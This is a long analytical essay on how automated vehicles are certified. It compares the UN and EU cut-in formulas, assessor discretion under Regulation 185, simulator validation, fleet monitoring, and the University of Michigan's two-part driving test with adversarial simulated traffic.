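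The formula for cut-ins leaves out some of the most dangerous ones. In the text that Lexploria reproduces, it applies only if the other vehicle is slower than the car and holds its speed, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. It therefore does not cover a fraudster who cuts in and then brakes hard, or a driver who swerves across without warning. In conditions that the formula does not cover, the system must do at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could, and the manufacturer must demonstrate this in a separate assessment. The simulated drivers used as benchmarks brake but do not steer around the obstacle, so a crash can be classed as unpreventable even when a swerve would have avoided it.

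The formula also does not account for appearance. It gives the same gap for a white lorry at noon and a dark motorcycle in the rain, although the motorcycle may be much harder for a camera to detect. The formula does not set a required success rate for the car either.

### Scenario tests in EU law

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies the same idea to vehicles that drive themselves without supervision, such as shuttles in a fixed area, vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs and cars that park themselves. Its cut-in limit separates the quantities that Regulation 157 rolls together:

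$$\text{TTC} \geq \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

β is the vehicle's maximum deceleration, ρ is the time it needs to start braking, and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. Only half of τ counts because the brakes slow the vehicle while their force builds up. For most vehicles, β is 6 m/s², ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds, which makes the allowance for delay 0.25 seconds instead of 0.35. For a vehicle with standing or unbelted passengers, β is 2.4 m/s² and τ is 0.12 seconds.

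| Closing speed | Smallest gap under Regulation 157 | Smallest gap under EU rules, belted passengers | Smallest gap under EU rules, standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 1.6 m | 1.3 m | 2.1 m |
| 30 km/h | 8.7 m | 7.9 m | 15.8 m |
| 60 km/h | 29.0 m | 27.3 m | 60.5 m |

Hard braking would throw standing passengers to the floor, so the rules exempt shuttles that carry them from handling many of the cut-ins that an ordinary car must handle. That may well be the right policy, but it means that two vehicles certified against cut-ins can have passed very different tests.

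Under the EU rules, timing starts when the other vehicle is more than 30 cm into the lane. If that vehicle drifts sideways at 1 metre per second, a 10 cm error in its measured position shifts the start by 0.1 seconds. In that time, a car closing at 30 km/h covers 0.83 metres, which is the entire difference between the UN and EU limits at that speed. Laboratories that cannot measure sideways position to within a few centimetres may therefore disagree about which side of the limit the same run falls on.

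The EU limits also apply "independently of environmental conditions". A snow-covered road may allow braking of only 2 or 3 m/s², so a car cannot meet the limits there, and its manufacturer would have to exclude snow from the operational design domain (ODD).

Before approving a vehicle, the authority must run or witness a minimum set of tests that fit the ODD, including physical tests. The vehicle has to avoid a stationary car, a pedestrian walking across at 5 km/h, perhaps with a ball or shopping bag nearby, and a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h. It must follow a vehicle that brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more. In a test for false alarms, it may not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it could safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. If a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the vehicle may hit them only if it has slowed by at least 20 km/h before impact.

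The cut-in tests must include both avoidable and unavoidable collisions, with cars, motorcycles and bicycles cutting in at constant speed, while accelerating and while slowing down. The formula uses only the closing speed at the moment of the cut-in, so its result is unclear for a vehicle that then slows down. The number of runs is also not set, so it is unclear how to treat a car that passes nine times out of ten.

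The authority, not the maker, chooses the combinations of speed, target, position and road curvature, and records them so that others can repeat the test set-up. It must be possible to derive pass and fail criteria for every safety-relevant combination in the approved operating range, much like NHTSA's rule about the word "any". A maker may depart from the listed parameters, but must document its own safety measures and assumptions, support them with data from vehicles in service, and show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk.

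Two other provisions address problems from the school-bus example. If the system needs changes before it can run at the test site, such as new map data, the test report must document them and show that they do not affect the result. An identification number also ties each approval to the relevant software.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds tests for automated valet parking, in which a car finds its own parking space at up to 30 km/h. Some are precise enough for another laboratory to copy. For example, the tester puts an object in the car's path just behind a curve or within a metre of the point where a downward ramp reaches its constant slope. In others, the tester targets the sensors by covering one while the car is moving, or by placing objects at random in the car's path that have little contrast with the background or an awkward reflectivity.

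The amendment is less exact about what counts as a pass. It replaces the cut-in formula with a duty to avoid *all* collisions with anything cutting in, crossing or lying in the car's path. At 10 km/h, a car with the EU's braking figures needs 1.3 metres to stop, so it can't avoid a child who runs out from behind a pillar one metre ahead. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, so two authorities could judge such a case differently. The maker specifies the "smallest relevant object", which is the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and several tests use that object. If the maker specifies a standing toddler, the system won't automatically be tested with a crawling baby, though the authority can ask for additional scenarios.

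### What Regulation 185 requires

Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Global Technical Regulation 26 is its counterpart for countries, including the United States, that belong to a separate UN agreement. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) lists the draft's main requirements. Some cover the driving itself and the system's interactions with its users. Many of the others apply to the maker, which must run a safety management system, show that its test environments are adequate, submit a safety case and monitor its vehicles after sale.

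A safety management system is the set of processes an organisation uses to find and control risks. In the older EU rules, which also include this element, the authority audits the system and issues a certificate for up to three years. It must withdraw the certificate if it finds serious failings that the maker does not fix at once. An assessor, meaning the approval authority or a technical service working for it, then checks the safety case and runs confirmatory tests to verify the maker's results.

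The performance requirements are broad. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) quotes the draft global regulation as requiring the system to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver" and not to cause collisions. It objects that no one has defined that driver in measurable terms, and that an unconditional ban on causing collisions does not account for blocked sensors, stopping distances and the unpredictable behaviour of others. A July 2026 guidance proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would have makers explain how they determine and apply the standard of a competent and careful driver. The maker would then propose both the acceptance criterion and the evidence that its car meets it. Levy and Perl's two-stage rule is meant to prevent this, although here the maker's explanation must at least be acceptable to the authority.

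The drafters relied on these elements more than on strict tests, probably in part because the vehicles vary so widely. A list of tests for a motorway lorry is of little use for a shuttle on a hospital campus, and the working group's mandate requires rules that do not favour one technology. In 2022, the European Commission gave complexity as its reason for supplementing tests with the manufacturer's documentation.

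The European Commission suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as a possible overall acceptance criterion. To support that figure with 95% confidence, a fleet would have to drive for about 30 million hours without a death, which is far more than any programme of track tests provides.

Regulation 185 is harder to enforce where its requirements and assessment provisions don't match. In September 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a paper, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, listing requirements that have no specific provision for assessing them and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. A maker whose car fails an assessment with no matching requirement can reasonably ask which rule it has broken. The United Kingdom set out several options, including removing the assessment section.

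China's representative said in January that the national regulation builds on the global draft but adds more detailed provisions, according to the minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that China published a mandatory standard on 30 July 2026, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

### The legal position

WP.29 voted for both regulations at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the agreement of the draft of Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026. Unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, that is, by the end of January 2027, the draft will count as adopted and enter into force the same day. No authority can yet grant an approval under the regulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put entry into force roughly a month away, which is wrong for Regulation 185.

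Global Technical Regulation 26 needs no such period, because the vote in WP.29 establishes it. But it does not bind carmakers directly. As NHTSA explains, each party is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and a party that finds it can't do so sends WP.29 a written explanation. In the United States, the text would also have to meet the legal requirement that standards be objective.

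The choice of assessor is important because countries recognize each other's approvals. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland asked at the January session whether the draft's rules on the competence of authorities also apply to a "receiving" authority, one that accepts another country's approval. The United Kingdom replied that they apply only to the authority granting the approval. A receiving country may therefore have nobody able to repeat the assessment it relies on.

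### How far an assessor may vary the scenarios

A manufacturer will naturally present scenarios that its car handles well, so how adversarial the testing is under Regulation 185 depends largely on what the assessor can add. In April 2026, the international engineering society SAE, whose crash-test dummy specification the Sixth Circuit found too loose in 1972, proposed a way to address this. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal, numbered ADS-20-23.

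Under the regulation, an assessor who notices a situation missing from the manufacturer's evidence may tell the manufacturer and request further tests "under agreed upon protocols". The assessor may also decide that existing scenarios need different starting conditions, parameter ranges or assumed weather. These variations can lie inside the car's operational design domain (ODD), at its edge, or beyond it, to test how the car behaves as it leaves the conditions it was designed for.

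If the maker has shown that its car safely handles a 14-metre cut-in on a dry road at noon, the assessor could ask for a 12-metre cut-in with a low sun behind the other vehicle. If the car is slow to respond, the assessor could try a paler vehicle next, which would make the test adaptive.

SAE's limits on the assessor are sound in principle. Variations should be reasonable, suit the abilities of the simulators and other tools in use, and allow comparison with the maker's first results or the system's expected behaviour. The second condition worries me more in simulation than on a track, because it could reward a maker for using a poor simulator. If the maker's software cannot model glare, a request for low sun would not suit the tool, and the assessor would have to test on a track and wait for the right weather.

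The maker would also learn of each new scenario before producing the evidence, so the proposal offers little scope for surprise.

A companion SAE proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, describes confirmatory testing as a check that the manufacturer's testing was accurate. It makes an exception for tests on public roads that nobody can replicate precisely, so an assessor cannot check a claim based on such tests by repeating them. The European Commission proposed its own wording on 30 April. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this wording would let the assessor draw scenarios from the system description and the claims in the safety case, and run them in simulation if the tools can do so.

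Such wording belongs in a guidance document that interprets both regulations. The draft of 15 May covers approaches to confirmatory testing, but GlobalAutoRegs describes it as introducing no new obligations. Even if the final version includes SAE's text in full, the assessor's power to require a scenario will have to come from the regulation itself. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists March 2027 as the possible adoption date for the guidance, so Regulation 185 could be in force for several weeks before the guidance is final.

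The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers in the United States, supported the global regulation and its combination of simulation, track and road tests. However, it argued that third-party or witnessed testing may lack the technical capacity to judge a system across complex situations. It asked for objective, scenario-based measures and acceptance criteria, and for freedom to choose how to meet them. These requests are compatible only if someone sets the scenarios and the pass mark, which Regulation 185 largely leaves open.

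Discretion also makes approvals depend on who does the assessing. If a car fails 10 out of 1,000 possible cases and passes the rest every time, an assessor who picks 50 cases at random has about a 40% chance of finding a failure. Two assessors working separately would then reach opposite verdicts about 48% of the time. A skilled assessor should do better than random choice, but the verdict then depends on the assessor's skill. Even if each failure is reproducible, a second assessor who picks different cases may find a failure where the first found none.

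A July 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), sets out what should happen when a confirmatory test goes badly. The assessor gives the results to the manufacturer, which runs the same tests. If the manufacturer gets the same results, it develops a remedy. If not, the two sides discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next.

Intermittent failures would cause the same problem here as for NHTSA. If the car fails one run in ten, ten repeats by the maker would have only a 65% chance of exposing a failure, so the outcome depends on how many repeats the parties run. Unlike NHTSA, the assessor has some leverage, because the car stays off the market in the meantime.

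### When a simulator counts as evidence

Simulation lets a maker try thousands of cut-ins that would be slow or dangerous to stage, and search algorithms depend on it. An authority has to decide whether a simulated pass is evidence of how the real car would behave. The European Commission's 2022 rules set out a procedure for this, called a credibility assessment.

The maker first states the simulator's purpose and assumptions. It checks the code for errors and estimates the numerical error in the calculations. It then varies the inputs slightly to find which affect the results most. Next, it validates the simulator by comparing simulated and real runs on measures such as the detection rate, the moment the brakes come on and the time to collision. Finally, it estimates the remaining uncertainty and adds a safety margin. If the simulated closest distance between two cars can be off by half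 a metre, for instance, a simulated miss of 30 cm should not count as a safe pass.

The rules also require that a simulation with random elements can be rerun deterministically. In practice, this means storing the software version and either the random numbers or the seed that generates them. An assessor can then replay a failure exactly, which is impossible on a test track. But this is repeatability only in the narrow sense, because a rerun also reproduces the simulator's mistakes. If the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator for a confirmatory test, agreement with the manufacturer's result is therefore weak evidence. Reproducibility would require a second, separately built simulator to produce the same failure.

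The procedure is weaker where it compares simulated runs with real ones. The manufacturer justifies how much the two may differ, so it helps set the standard its own simulator must meet. It also chooses the validation scenarios, which are supposed to be enough to show that the simulator will behave the same way in other scenarios. Adversarial search relies heavily on that assumption because it seeks out unusual combinations of conditions, where the simulator may produce a collision that wouldn't happen in reality or miss a real flaw in the car. Track tests of the failures it finds can expose false collisions, but not flaws the simulator missed.

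The authority can review the manufacturer's documents and run physical tests of the complete simulator. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers the equivalent rules in the global regulation "extremely prescriptive", because they cover even the qualifications of individual staff, but complains that they give no benchmark for sufficient validation. The second complaint is stronger, because a manufacturer can follow every step and still not know whether the authority will accept the result.

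### Software that keeps changing

Some driverless systems now use a single AI model for the whole task, from camera image to steering command. In October 2026, Japan raised the difficulty of regulating these "end-to-end" systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, Japan's paper says they respond flexibly and rely less on detailed maps, but its concerns include reproducibility and the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident. If such a car fails a test, an assessor may be unable to tell which change in the scene caused the failure, and so which details another laboratory must copy to repeat it.

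Later that month, the Netherlands instead proposed an AI management system, an organisational layer covering the manufacturer's data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. One stated advantage is that authorities would not need AI test procedures for particular products or a new approval for each model update.

There is a good case for relying less on product tests, because a maker may update its model many times a year and a test procedure written around one kind of model could be out of date before it becomes law. But a well-run process can still produce an inadequate update, as Waymo's school-bus fix suggests. A short fixed test after each relevant update would have checked that fix with little effort, and a management system could require one. Dropping product tests altogether would leave the authority with evidence mostly about the maker rather than the car.

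### Leaving the rest to monitoring

When approval relies on a safety case and a modest number of tests, much of the uncertainty about a car's safety must be resolved on public roads, among people who never agreed to take part. Supporters of monitoring can reply that this is unavoidable because some failures appear only after millions of hours, and that looking for them systematically is better than pretending the tests have found them all.

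Under the European Commission's 2022 rules, a maker must notify the authorities without delay of any crash that causes an injury needing medical assistance, sets off an airbag or does more than a certain amount of damage. It has a month to report shorter-term problems that it needs to remedy. Each year it must also show that performance on the road is consistent with what the authority assessed before sale. This yearly duty is a strength of the approach because performance on the road can show that the safety case was wrong.

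Monitoring can expose a dangerous fleet fairly quickly, but it takes much longer to confirm that a fleet is safe. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, covers 15,000 hours daily. If its true rate is ten times the suggested limit, or one death per million hours, the first death, which is what reveals the danger in this calculation, will come after about 67 days on average. Confirming that a good fleet meets the limit takes about five and a half years without a death.

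Near misses could give an earlier warning. A European Commission paper from October, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested simple indicators on recorded driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that a randomly chosen crash looked riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Guesswork would score 0.5. This indicator is useful for spotting a trend across a fleet, but it would raise many false alarms about individual journeys because normal driving is so much more common than crashing.

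Limiting the number of vehicles also limits the harm while evidence builds up. The EU has capped driverless vehicles at 1,500 registrations per type per year, and the European Commission chose to lift the cap first for valet parking at no more than 30 km/h. Makers in the EU must also report newly identified safety-relevant scenarios, and the UN working party's draft priorities for 2027 include rules for exchanging information about scenarios. If those rules extend to assessors, they could turn a failure in one maker's cars into a confirmatory test for other makers' cars.

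## The University of Michigan's two-part driving test

Under Regulation 185, the verdict on a car can depend on which scenarios an assessor thinks to try. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Michigan, describes a method that leaves most of that choice to traffic data and random sampling. The method consists of two tests for an outside body to run. The Behavioral Competency Test puts a car through set encounters, like a human driving test, and passes or fails it. The Driving Intelligence Test places the car in simulated traffic, makes a nearby vehicle drive adversarially at chosen moments and estimates how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic.

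*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came out in the same month, October 2026, and reports the results of applying both tests to Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system.

### Fourteen encounters

The first test covers 14 competencies, such as responding to a cut-in, turning left across traffic, joining a roundabout and stopping for a pedestrian who steps into the road away from a crosswalk. The types of crash these competencies cover made up 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county in 2021.

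The team defines each cut-in by the gap and the speed difference between the two vehicles when the other vehicle starts to move sideways. From then on, that vehicle holds its speed and does not react to the tested car. The team sorted the possible cases into five risk levels based on how human drivers braked in 11,701 real cut-ins from a public dataset.

| Risk level | Braking needed to avoid a crash | In the test? |
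|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 0.27 m/s² | No |
| Low | 0.27 to 1.96 m/s² | Yes |
| Medium | 1.96 to 4.41 m/s² | Yes |
| High | 4.41 to 7.06 m/s² | Yes |
| Infeasible | Over 7.06 m/s² | No |

The upper limit is the team's figure for the hardest braking possible on a dry road. On this scale, the 14-metre cut-in at a closing speed of 10 metres per second requires braking at about 3.6 m/s² and counts as medium risk. The 4-metre version requires 12.5 m/s², so the team leaves it out of the test.

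Nobody can run every combination of gap and speed, so Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. They apply this assumption over a wider range for easy cases than for hard ones, so they place the hard cases closer together. If the car passes every test case, it receives a certificate for that competency at a stated confidence level, 95% in this study.

That 95% confidence is weaker than it sounds because, in the cut-in example, the team assumes zero probability of a hidden failure near any case the car passed. The cut-in competency has 36 cases. Under the zero-failure formula, which makes no such assumption, 36 random passes would only rule out failure rates above about 8%.

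Each case runs three times. One collision in any run fails the case, the competency and the whole test.

### How Autoware.Universe did

Autoware.Universe passed six competencies and failed eight, over 783 cases and about 2,350 simulated runs.

| Failed competency | Cases | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% |
| Oncoming vehicle drifting into the car's lane | 51 | 71.2% |
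| Vehicle turning left across the car's path | 99 | 55.6% |
| Vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 45.9% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32.4% |
| Joining a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% |
| Vehicle turning right in front of the car | 72 | 2.8% |
| Turning left across traffic | 91 | 2.6% |

When another vehicle turned left across the car's path, every case had the same result in all three runs, with 55 ending in a collision and 44 without one. Results were less stable near the limit of the car's abilities. When the car itself turned left, five cases produced seven collisions, and none of the five failed in all three runs. If each of those cases fails as often as it did here, a laboratory that ran every case once would still fail the car on this competency about 97% of the time. The verdict on a competency can be more reproducible than the result of a single case, at least for a car this weak.

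Small differences in staging explain some of the disagreement. In one case, a vehicle made a right turn in front of the car. The car crashed without braking in two runs and braked in time to avoid a crash in the other. The initial time to collision was 1.14 or 1.15 seconds in the runs that ended in a crash and 1.21 seconds in the one that didn't.

Only collisions count towards the verdict, and some of the passes look odd. Autoware.Universe followed other vehicles with a gap of 5.5 to 9.4 seconds, when 0.9 to 2.2 seconds is normal. It passed the traffic light competency although every stop ended beyond the stop line. Liu and colleagues grade caution separately, on a scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative, but the grade cannot change a pass into a fail.

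The pass for cut-ins may also be less impressive than the risk labels suggest. At least 43 of the 108 runs were labeled high-risk, which should mean that the car had to brake at 4.41 m/s² or more. But the team's own measurements show that only two runs needed more than 2 m/s². This may be because the labels are based on the car arriving at its usual speed, and a car that has already slowed down faces an easier case.

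### Tests that no car can pass, and tests that any car can

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a driving test can fail to be informative.

A false rejection happens when a test is too hard for any car. One method they review started other vehicles at random positions and drove them at constant speed, and those vehicles were to blame for all 1,109 crashes. With AV-Fuzzer, a better-known search tool, the other vehicles were to blame for 151 of 192 crashes. Counting crashes can also exaggerate how much a search has found. A third method produced 52 crashes, of which only four were distinct.

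The Michigan test avoids much of this by leaving out infeasible cases, though some of its failures are still debatable. In 63 of the 165 collisions with left-turning vehicles, the other driver began to turn when the car was within 1.3 metres of the conflict zone or already past its boundary, so braking could hardly have helped. These cases may have stayed in because the risk levels for turning traffic also count accelerating clear as a way to avoid a collision. The other 102 collisions are much stronger evidence, because the car had about two seconds or more to respond and either braked far too gently or never braked.

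Li and colleagues would probably reject this encounter, since the other driver turns across the tested car's path even though the tested car has priority. They recommend short scenarios in which the tested car must give way and everyone else obeys the traffic rules, so that responsibility for a crash is clear. But drivers do misjudge left turns, and certification without such drivers leaves out a common danger. It seems better to keep them in the test and state limits on their behavior, as the UN formula does for cut-ins.

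A false acceptance happens when an unsafe car passes the test by luck. Suppose two vehicles approach a merge at the same speed, and they collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same moment. A car that does not react to the other vehicle will still pass whenever their distances to the merge differ by more than 10 metres. Li and colleagues therefore want every test case to be one that the car would fail if it kept a constant speed.

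By that standard, some of the Michigan passes mean little. When an oncoming vehicle drifted into its lane, Autoware.Universe did not steer aside in any of 153 runs. It avoided a collision in 44 of them, but 24 of those runs ended before the two vehicles reached each other.

The more serious objection is that most test methods assume a car is "rational", meaning that if it passes a hard case it will pass the easier ones. They also assume "determinacy", or that a car able to complete a manoeuvre from one starting point can complete it from any point along the way. Li and colleagues tested eight open autopilots and found that most did not have these properties.

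The Michigan results suggest the same thing. With left-turning vehicles, Autoware.Universe crashed in 61% of high-risk runs, 65% of medium-risk runs and 41% of low-risk runs. Two low-risk roundabout cases ended in a crash all six times, because the car pulled ahead of a merging vehicle, braked almost to a stop and was hit from behind. The assumption that similar cases give similar results can still hold, because it applies only to close neighbours. But the method samples low-risk cases least densely, and this car failed in many of them.

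### How the Driving Intelligence Test works

The second test does not need a list of cases. It runs as follows:

1. **Build ordinary traffic.** Simulated vehicles drive around a copy of Mcity, the university's test track, in patterns learned from real driving data. Each simulated driver occasionally overlooks one of the six nearest vehicles for a short time, which produces crashes. The team adjusted these lapses until the simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash records.
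2. **Look for danger.** At every time step, the software considers what each nearby vehicle could do next. It multiplies the probability of each move in ordinary traffic by the probability that the move would lead to a crash with the tested car. For the second probability, it uses a model of a human driver in place of the car.
3. **Turn one vehicle hostile.** If any vehicle scores above zero, the one with the highest score becomes much more likely to make its dangerous moves. The others drive normally.
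4. **Record the weight.** The software divides the probability of these moves in ordinary traffic by their probability in the test.
5. **Average the results.** Each crash counts according to its weight, and a run without a crash counts as zero.

In symbols, the estimate from *n* runs is

$$\hat{P}(\text{crash}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{crash in run } i\}$$

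In this importance sampling formula, *x*<sub>i</sub> is everything the surrounding traffic did in run *i*, *P* is its probability in ordinary traffic, and *q* is its probability in the test.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once in 1,000 trips and the car crashes in 10% of cut-ins. Its true crash rate from cut-ins is then 1 in 10,000 trips. If the test stages the cut-in on half of its runs, 5% of all runs end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and multiplying 5% by 0.002 gives the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

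Suppose two laboratories make 1,000 runs each. One sees 44 crashes and the other 57, in different places and after different manoeuvres. Their estimates are 0.88 and 1.14 in 10,000, both within the expected error of about 0.27 in 10,000 either way at 95% confidence. A laboratory would have to simulate about 526,000 trips to get an equally precise estimate without staging anything.

This is a promising way to reconcile adversarial testing with repeatable verdicts. The individual runs can be unpredictable, so a maker can't tune its system to a known list of cases, but the estimate is still repeatable within a stated error. A regulation could fix the traffic model and the number of runs, and require the upper end of the error range to be below a limit.

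### A crash rate 1,000 times the human figure

Autoware.Universe drove about 3,500 simulated laps, which took 936 hours of computing. Liu and colleagues estimate that it crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Part of the difference may be that the simulation includes contacts at under 5 mph and drivers do not report every bump, but that could hardly explain a factor of 1,000.

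The laps also exposed faults that the set encounters had not been designed to find. At one small roundabout, the car got stuck while planning a new path around a vehicle that had edged into its way. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions, and the software's developers fixed it after the team reported it. The car also stopped at a green light for a vehicle facing a red one, because its software ignored traffic lights when predicting how other vehicles would move.

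The text gives no error interval for the crash rate, although the case for repeatability depends on one. Readers cannot calculate it from the number of laps alone, because crashes are weighted differently and a few heavily weighted ones could dominate the average. Li and colleagues criticise driving tests for reporting failure rates without such measures. The verdict on Autoware.Universe is clear without an interval, but whether a car that crashes about as often as a human driver passed would depend on it.

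No second laboratory has confirmed the figure. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) reported exactly the same rate in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, an earlier version of the study, so the 2026 paper probably reuses the original runs. The earlier version also gives two different results for Autoware.Universe on the first test, with six scenarios passed in the abstract and eight in the introduction.

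### What "unbiased" leaves out

Liu and colleagues describe the estimate as unbiased, which in statistics means that its average over many repetitions of the test would equal the true value. The true value here is the crash rate in the simulated traffic, which may differ from the rate on real roads.

If dangerous cut-ins really happen once in 500 trips instead of once in 1,000, the car in the example crashes in 2 trips out of 10,000, but the test result will still be 1 in 10,000. Extra runs narrow the error range around the wrong number, which in a way makes things worse. The Michigan team checked its traffic against real crash rates, crash types and locations. But those records mostly cover people driving among other people, and drivers may behave differently behind a car that leaves a nine-second gap or stops at a green light. The team had no real data for checking the simulated traffic's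 speed, density or waiting times.

Two laboratories with different traffic models could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same car, even if each reported a small error. An authority could prevent this by prescribing one model for all laboratories, as NHTSA does with its crash dummies, but the model's mistakes would then affect every laboratory's results.

Importance sampling is unbiased only if every crash that could happen in ordinary traffic has some chance of happening in the test. The sampler selects moves that would endanger a human driver, but software can also fail in situations a human would find easy, and the test may miss these rare failures.

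Suppose the car in the example has a second fault, unrelated to cut-ins, that causes a crash in 1 ordinary trip out of 20,000. The car's true crash rate is now 1.5 in 10,000. Only half of the test runs are ordinary trips, so a laboratory that makes 1,000 runs has about a 2.5% chance of seeing the fault. About 97.5% of laboratories will miss it and report about 1 in 10,000 with a small margin of error. The rest will see one crash with a weight of about 2 and report about 21 in 10,000. These estimates average to the true rate, but none of them is close to it.

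The published formula for turning a vehicle hostile probably contains a misprint, and a laboratory working from the paper alone could not calculate the weights. The text of Part I describes a mixture of ordinary driving and dangerous moves, which would keep every move possible. The formula omits the ordinary part and multiplies the rest by 3,000, so the probabilities would add up to 3,000 instead of 1.

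The crash rate also excludes any errors in the car's perception. To simplify the simulation, the team gave Autoware.Universe the true positions of all other road users instead of camera or radar data. A car that overlooked one pedestrian in a hundred would therefore get the same result as one that overlooked none. Feeding positions into the software also requires access to its internals, which a manufacturer might refuse, although the team presents the method as a "black-box" test that needs no knowledge of them.

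### From simulation to the track

The team also tried both tests on real cars at Mcity, mainly to show that it could be done. A Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software faced five cases of a left-turning vehicle and five of a child crossing away from a crosswalk. Both were dummies on low robotic platforms that a car can drive over safely. The Tesla passed all ten cases. This version of the test was black-box, since the team attached only a satellite positioning receiver to the car. But ten passes, even from a random sample, cannot rule out a failure rate of 25%.

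For the Driving Intelligence Test, a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware.Universe drove on the empty track among virtual vehicles. The car again received their true positions directly. Liu and colleagues report several kinds of crash, similar to those in the simulation, but no crash rate. In one crash, a virtual vehicle ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed but still hit it. Li and colleagues would not count this crash against the car, but a crash rate should include it because real drivers also run red lights.

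Track equipment adds its own errors. If the virtual traffic lags behind the real car, a cut-in starts at a different gap from the one the software chose, so the weight is wrong for the event that occurred. In *VP-AutoTest*, Cui, Fang and colleagues (2025) built a similar mix of real and virtual traffic at Tongji University in Shanghai and compared it with real driving. The movements matched closely, with correlations of at least 0.985 in five kinds of scenario, but they oscillated more on the test platform. The team attributes this to delays and simplified models of the other vehicles. The platform's roadside units can take up to 0.2 seconds to pass on information, and a car closing at 10 metres per second covers 2 metres in that time. High correlations over whole journeys are therefore weak evidence that the platform accurately reproduces near misses, where a 2-metre error can change the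 outcome.

### Adversaries that adapt to the car

In the Driving Intelligence Test, the hostile vehicles' moves already depend on the tested car's position, so two cars will face different manoeuvres. Their results are still comparable because the weights convert both into estimates of the crash rate in the same model of ordinary traffic. Other adaptive tests don't have this correction.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, trained a simulated vehicle to act as an examiner, in a system called ExamPPO. It learned by trial and error, earning a reward at each step that depended on a setting α:

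$$r = \sin(\alpha)\,r_{\text{adv}} + \cos(\alpha)\,r_{\text{eff}} + \text{penalties and collision term}$$

The first term rewards the examiner for obstructing the tested car, for instance by blocking its path or making it stop. The second rewards the examiner for making normal progress. Raising α gives more weight to obstruction relative to progress. The team used five levels of α and tested three driving policies against the examiner at a junction without traffic lights.

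| Collision rate | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based policy | 2% | 0% | 28% | 96% | 98% |
| Learned policy | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% | 96% |
| Learned policy with memory | 30% | 24% | 32% | 98% | 98% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the policy with memory is the most robust. The table gives little support for this, because that policy crashed in 30% of runs at the gentlest level, where the others almost never crashed. A certifier using level 2 as the test would reject it and accept the other two. All three policies fail at level 4, where the examiner lingers in the tested car's lane.

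The scale is also less smooth than the formula suggests. The examiner loses a point for a collision at levels 1 and 2 but gains one from level 3 up, which probably explains much of the jump after level 2. A higher level is also not always harder. When the rule-based policy had to merge from a ramp, it crashed in 18% of runs at level 4 and 16% at level 5.

ExamPPO gives two cars the same test if the authority keeps the trained examiner, the level, the starting positions and the random seeds fixed. The examiner's moves will differ between the cars, but the rule that produces them is identical. Another laboratory can repeat the test with a copy of the software, but if it trains its own examiner from the published description, it will get a different opponent. The collision rates also don't show how often a car would crash in ordinary traffic, because nobody knows how often a driver like the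 level 4 examiner appears there.

VP-AutoTest adjusts the difficulty during the test. When the tested car is performing well, the software makes the surrounding vehicles more aggressive. In one example, a vehicle going straight speeds up from 9 to 12 km/h to get through a junction first, and the tested car fails to give way while turning left. Cui and colleagues report that these adjustments raised the share of hazardous moments, those with less than 2.5 seconds to a possible collision, from 2.64% to 5.80%.

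A better car gets a harder test, so a good car and a mediocre one could both have hazardous moments 5.80% of the time. Adaptive school exams solve the same problem by trying out every question on many candidates, then giving more credit for the harder ones. An authority could similarly try out a set of frozen adversaries on many reference cars, then certify a car according to the hardest adversary it can handle. Three driving policies are far too few to establish such a scale.

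Another laboratory could confirm a failure on the same car with the same software by replaying the hostile vehicle's recorded path. The recording would be of little use for comparing car models, because a car that reaches the junction a second later may never meet the hostile vehicle.

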